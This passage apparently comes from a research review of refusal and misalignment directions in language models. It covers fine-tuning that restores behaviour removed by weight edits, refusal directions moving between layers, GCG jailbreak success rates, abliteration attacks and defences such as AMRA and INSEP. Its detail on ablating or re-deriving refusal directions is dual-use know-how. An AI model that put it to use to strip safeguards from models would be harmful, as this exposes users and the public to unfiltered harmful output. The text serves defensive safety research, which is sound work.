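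One of three explanations Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered was that the selected features had changed their meaning. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20 well, which makes this less likely but doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning. Another was that later layers had learned to bypass the block. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so its return didn't require changes in those layers.

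The remaining explanation was that other features in layer 20 had taken over. Misalignment disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activations of each generated token with those of the original model, so the signal passed through layer 20. They then searched that layer again and found more features that could control misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during long training.

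That last result needs a control, because blocking more features generally reduced misalignment more. In one-epoch tests, blocking features found after misalignment returned did not clearly work better than blocking equally large sets from other sources. Blocking the same number of additional features from the original search during long training would show whether the new ones are specifically responsible. Even so, freezing, patching and the new search all point to a move within the same layer or to an earlier one.

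### Refusal that returns while the edit stays

Ordinary fine-tuning can also restore a behaviour removed from the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to weaken or remove their refusal direction. They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used about 262,000 general examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement learning used a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

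| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, while reinforcement learning removed 2%. The two methods used different data and settings, so the comparison does not show which one preserves edits better. The same supervised training raised the average refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%. It raised the rate of unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%, so the edited SOLAR still refused less than it would have without the edit.

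An edit's effect seems to survive further training better when fewer of the training examples contradict it. Glass and colleagues also edited the models to give shorter answers, which few of the training examples contradicted. Supervised fine-tuning preserved 73% of that effect on average, although SOLAR lost all of it.

To see whether training had reversed the refusal edit, they measured how strongly the output matrices wrote along the removed direction d:

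ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

ρ is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the matrices write along d as strongly as they did originally. After supervised fine-tuning, ρ averaged 1.0% for the refusal edit and never exceeded 1.9%. Across all experiments, training reversed at most 0.79% of the full weight change. Glass and colleagues conclude that training bypassed the edit rather than reversing it.

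This is probably right, but a small ρ does not prove that the signal along d stayed small. The norm of dᵀW weights all input directions equally, while a refusal signal need only appear on harmful requests. Suppose an output matrix has 10,000 inputs and receives an input vector of length 1. A dᵀW of length 1 with no particular relation to that vector typically gives a product of about 0.01, while a dᵀW of length 0.02 that points the same way as the vector gives 0.02. A small weight change aligned with the input could therefore restore a noticeable signal, and training did change the weights along d about three times as much as along random directions.

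In Qwen and SOLAR, the edit weakened the direction without removing it. Later layers could have learned to respond more strongly to what was left, which would restore refusal through the same direction. These two models also recovered the most, but they come from different families than the three Llama models, so the type of edit may not be the reason.

Glass and colleagues expect that removing d again would no longer stop the refusals, but they did not test this or identify the new mechanism behind the refusals. An experimenter could measure activations along d on harmful prompts, then compare the effects of ablating d and ablating a re-derived direction.

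### A moved feature or an outdated estimate

Ablating an old vector can become much less effective after the direction it captured rotates by a modest angle. If the current refusal direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the old one, the two differ by 37°, but ablating the old vector leaves 60% of the signal's length. The model may still refuse, and an experimenter who tested only the old vector might conclude that refusal had moved somewhere else entirely.

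*RefusalGuard* (2026) separates two analyses of the fine-tuned model. An anchored analysis tracks its activations relative to the original refusal subspace to show whether the old signal has survived. A comparative analysis estimates the subspace again with the same procedure to show whether the geometry has changed.

After fine-tuning, the best layer for writing in a direction can change even if the old direction remains useful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested combinations of directions and layers in a Llama-2-7B-chat model fine-tuned on medical data. The chosen combination wrote the original model's refusal direction into the layer where the fine-tuned model's direction was found. Similarly, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that a fixed probe can stop detecting harmful content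 even though the activations still encode it linearly.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the refusal direction moved from a late layer to the first. They trained Mistral-7B with R2D2, which keeps updating a pool of GCG jailbreaks and teaches the model to refuse them. At five checkpoints, they computed refusal directions by difference in means, discarded any whose ablation changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much, and scored the rest on how well each controlled refusal and compliance.

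| Training step | Layer of the best direction | Success of a fixed set of attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 23 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 24 | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0% | 22.8% |

The early robustness was of little use because the model also refused every safe prompt. By step 500 it answered most safe prompts, but GCG attacks made for that checkpoint succeeded 61.3% of the time. The effective rank of the candidate directions, a measure of how many dimensions they span, stayed near 1.24, so refusal had not spread over more directions. Refusal can spread this way when training removes one direction after another.

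Lan and colleagues call the change of layer a relocation, but they add that directions in late layers could still separate harmful from safe prompts. Some had only become less usable under the limit on side effects. The winning direction's score also fell from 1.91 at step 30 to 1.07 at step 500, and the refusal part of that score fell from about 0.97 to 0.20. Layer 0 may therefore have come first only because the limit on side effects ruled out better candidates.

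The ablation results also make it doubtful that refusal had moved to layer 0. Removing a direction that carries refusal should make a model refuse less. But at step 500, removing the best direction cut attack success from 25.0% to 0.3%, and removing three directions at that layer raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%. The intervention also made answers to ordinary requests less helpful. Removing these directions clearly changes the model's behaviour, but this may be because it disturbs the model's input, not because the directions carry a decision to refuse.

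Ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model moved the best direction to an early layer by step 50, sooner than R2D2 did, and rotated the refusal subspace by up to 53°, compared with 43° under R2D2. But 58% of the fixed attacks succeeded against that model at step 500, so neither a new layer nor a large rotation is a sign of robustness.

### Moving the refusal signal on purpose

Developers can also relocate a signal deliberately. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, describes AMRA, a defence that edits the weights without training. It changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they put the refusal signal in a random direction, called an alias. For one direction r, the output h of such a matrix becomes

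h′ = h + (a − r)(rᵀh)

where a is the alias. The signal's strength rᵀh stays the same, but it now multiplies a instead of r.

Later layers would process the altered stream incorrectly, so AMRA also corrects the matrices that read from it. Truong records their inputs on the same prompts before and after the change, then replaces each matrix W with W + WM, where M is a low-rank matrix fitted to make the outputs on the altered inputs match the original outputs as closely as possible.

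Moving the signal once, from r to a, would not stop an attacker who re-derives the direction, because the difference between the harmful and harmless means would then lie along a. The signal would not be weaker either, since the settings used for Llama-3-8B make a about 1.6 times as long as r. But AMRA edits many layers, and if each matrix has its own alias, a direction estimated at one layer misses much of what the other matrices write.

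Truong tested both versions of each model with a re-derived direction. In the table, a higher refusal score means a stronger tendency to refuse, and the last two columns give accuracy without ablation.

| Model | Refusal score | Score after ablation | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3-8B with AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | 56.2% | 74.1% |
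| Gemma-2-9B with AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 | 33.6% | 69.3% |

The gain in Llama is modest, and the attack was not a demanding test because the unprotected model's score stayed clearly positive. The gain in Gemma is much larger, but the score still ends below zero and the model loses 40% of its accuracy on arithmetic problems. Truong also notes that the defence is useless if an attacker has the original weights, so developers would have to apply it before release.

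INSEP, the defence by Brugere and colleagues that makes harmful and harmless activations overlap, doesn't specify where the signal should go. It trains the model to reduce

(mean_harmful − mean_harmless)² / (variance_harmful + variance_harmless)

with all four quantities measured along the current difference-in-means direction. Suppose the means are 10 apart and each variance is 4, which gives 100/8 = 12.5. Doubling all the activations gives 400/32, which is also 12.5, so the model can't satisfy this objective through larger activations. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. In tests on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, INSEP had the best average score among seven defences on a combined measure of safety and answer quality.

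This ratio can fall even if refusal still depends on the same direction. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have an activation of +5 along some direction, the other half have −5, and all harmless prompts have 0. The harmful and harmless averages are equal, so difference in means cannot detect the direction. But a later layer could still distinguish harmful prompts by their distance from zero, and ablating that one direction would stop the refusals. The tests included an attack that fits separate directions to different groups of harmful activations, which should be able to find such a split. A defence that defeats only difference in means may leave the refusal direction unchanged and just prevent the attacker from estimating it correctly.
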